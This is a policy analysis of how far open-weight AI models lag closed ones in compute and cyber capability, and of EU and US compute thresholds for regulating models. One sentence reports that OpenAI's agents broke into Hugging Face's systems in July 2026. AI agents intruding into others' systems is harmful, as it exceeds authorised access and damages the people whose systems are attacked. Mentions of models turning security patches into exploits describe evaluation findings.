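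That is a window of about five months. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has a commercial reason to stress the risks of open ones. Their post establishes that GLM-5.3 can do the same sort of thing as Mythos Preview, though not that it is equally capable. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

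Defenders also need time to act on the flaws they find. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. When defenders use a closed model to find and fix a flaw, the fix may therefore help attackers exploit it unless users receive the update quickly. An organisation that updates its software twice a year gets less than five months of protection from a five-month window.

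The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk does not yet cover open models. That would be reasonable if open models took several years to match closed ones. With a gap of a few months, an open-weight model with similar abilities could arrive soon after the closed one is reviewed, and the framework would not cover it.

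Openness has benefits that the window argument leaves out. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Anyone who wants to delay open releases has to weigh hindering attackers against depriving defenders of a tool.

### Does compute stand for capability?

Closed developers passed the current open-weight record for training compute about three years ago. If compute determined capability, the best open-weight models of 2026 would be about as good as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and governments would have had years to prepare for anything newer.

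The window is much shorter when measured by test scores. Epoch AI estimated it at about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index in early 2026, up from three. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released with open weights in April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). For comparison, GPT-4 scores 126.

The capability lag is longer in cyber, where the window argument matters most in practice. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* ranks GLM-5.3 highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, level with the closed models of half a year earlier. Even this lag is only about a fifth as long as the compute lag.

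AISI gets a similar result from its own tests. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short tasks ranging from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of someone with ten years of experience. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it uses fewer simulated networks, and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

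These gaps come from models released before open-weight developers had much time to respond to Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in those two models and says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

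The capability lag is much shorter than the compute lag, probably in part because developers with less compute invent better methods, copy those of others and distil stronger models, the three routes that Epoch AI discusses. Tuning to public benchmarks, unreleased closed models and overestimates of the compute used in the largest closed runs may also explain some of the difference.

The compute lag grew from about a year in mid-2024 to about three years, while the lag on the capabilities index hardly changed and AISI's cyber gap narrowed. Under Seger's reasoning, a regulator who tracked compute would therefore conclude that open-weight models needed less attention every year, while one who tracked cyber tests would conclude that they needed more.

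The capability lag is a better guide than the compute lag for planning a response to a particular danger, because a model's usefulness to attackers depends on what it can do, regardless of its training compute. The compute lag would matter more for an ability that required scale and couldn't be achieved through better methods. Cyber skill doesn't appear to be such an ability, at least at the level of early 2026.

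### The European line at 10²⁵ FLOP

Training compute has an advantage over test scores for lawmakers because developers know it in advance. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on this. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. The Act's preamble explains that developers can tell early because they allocate compute before training starts.

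Open-weight developers lose an exemption when a model crosses the threshold. Below it, a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights and information on the architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. Above the threshold, the developer must prepare that documentation. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

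Some of these duties are hard to apply to open-weight models. A developer can test a model before publishing it, but it can't see most incidents on other people's machines. Protecting the weights against theft is pointless once they are public. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, which would remove the official download but not existing copies. In practice, the Act can influence an open-weight model mainly before its release.

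Six open-weight models probably crossed the European line, and none came near the American one of 10²⁶:

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 38% |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Probably | 21% |
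| Grok 2 | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | about 10²⁵ | Probably, just | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | Probably | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5, for comparison | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No | 6% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining alone falls just short of the threshold, so its status depends on what other compute counts. Under another of the Act's recitals, the total includes all compute meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. That would cover DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and, on a natural reading, the training of the specialist models it used as teachers. With these included, V4 Pro is very probably over the threshold. A developer therefore cannot avoid the threshold by pretraining just under it if it then uses a lot of compute in later phases.

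Developers of the three models from 2024 have until August 2027 to comply, because those models were on the market before the duties began to apply in August 2025. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are outside the EU, but the Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, which includes offering it for download. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a third of the original training compute as the indicative threshold above which someone who modifies a model takes on its developer's duties. For Llama 3.1 405B that is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times what DeepSeek used to train V3 and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

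The presumption is a poor guide to how capable an open-weight model is. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128 on the capabilities index and is above the compute threshold, while Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and is below it, with less than a sixth of the compute. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model with the strongest known cyber abilities, may also fall below the threshold. It has no compute estimate, but its predecessor, GLM-5.2, probably took between 2 and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining.

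The Act lets the Commission correct this by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results, parameter count and number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms improve, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no such risk. But designation comes after someone has noticed the model's abilities, and if the weights are already public by then, the main opportunity to reduce the risk has passed.

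### The American lines at 10²⁶

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold ten times higher. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order did not stop anyone from publishing weights.

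President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. While it was in force, no open-weight run crossed the general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither did any released closed model with a central estimate from Epoch AI. The largest of these closed models, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used half that amount. About a month after the revocation, xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which both took more than 10²⁶ FLOP according to the hardware estimates. Neither company could have completed a run of that size in a month, so the order must have covered at least part of their training. Because open-weight runs stayed so much smaller, the reporting duty applied in practice only to closed developers.

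In the same month, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule on the spread of advanced AI. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limits this control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the control covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* confirms that models with public weights were exempt. According to King & Spalding, another law firm, closed models have historically been more advanced than open ones.

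*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's unofficial copy, extends the export control on closed model weights to those that foreign companies produce on American-controlled chips. Approved data centres had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and narrow any interface through which someone could extract them in six months or less. Yet the same guidelines exempt "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A developer could therefore need a licence to send closed weights to an office abroad, but not to publish them online.

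The rule also tied its threshold to open-weight models. It did not control a closed model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight one, since there would be little point in guarding it while foreigners could download something bigger. In effect,

control line = the larger of 10²⁶ operations and the largest open-weight run

According to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 10²⁶ FLOP was the initial figure. BIS had reason to expect it to change. If the compute used in the largest open-weight training run had grown fivefold a year from Llama 3.1 405B, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in about February 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule, and would now be about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

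The record has stayed at 3.8 × 10²⁵ instead. The rule was effective on publication in January 2025, but BIS gave companies 120 days to comply. In May, two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, so nobody ever had to follow it. The next table shows which closed runs would need export licences today under three assumptions about the open-weight record:

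| Open-weight record | Control line (FLOP) | Closed runs above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled at 3.8 × 10²⁵, as happened | 10²⁶ | Grok 3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4, probably GPT-4.5 |
| xAI publishes Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4, possibly GPT-4.5 |
| Fivefold growth a year since July 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | None with a published estimate |

If the open-weight record had stalled, the control's threshold would have stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP while closed runs grew past it. If the largest closed run is now between 1.8 and 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as extrapolations for late 2026 suggest, it is 18 to 46 times that threshold. A control aimed at a few of the most advanced models would have come to cover many mid-sized ones.

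The BIS rule would also have covered models no better than ones anyone can download. Grok 4 took an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scores 147 on the capabilities index, while Kimi K2.5 took 86 times less and scores 148. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the two models are roughly equal by this measure. xAI would still have had to protect Grok 4's weights from foreign buyers who could get an equivalent model for free. BIS included an adjustment for this situation, but it compared models by training compute rather than capability, so it would not have applied.

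A single company could also have raised the threshold for its competitors. If the rule had survived and xAI had published Grok 3's weights as Elon Musk promised, the threshold would have risen 4.6-fold in a day. Anthropic could then have exported the weights of Claude Opus 4 without a licence, even though Grok 3 was by then an old model and Claude had not changed.
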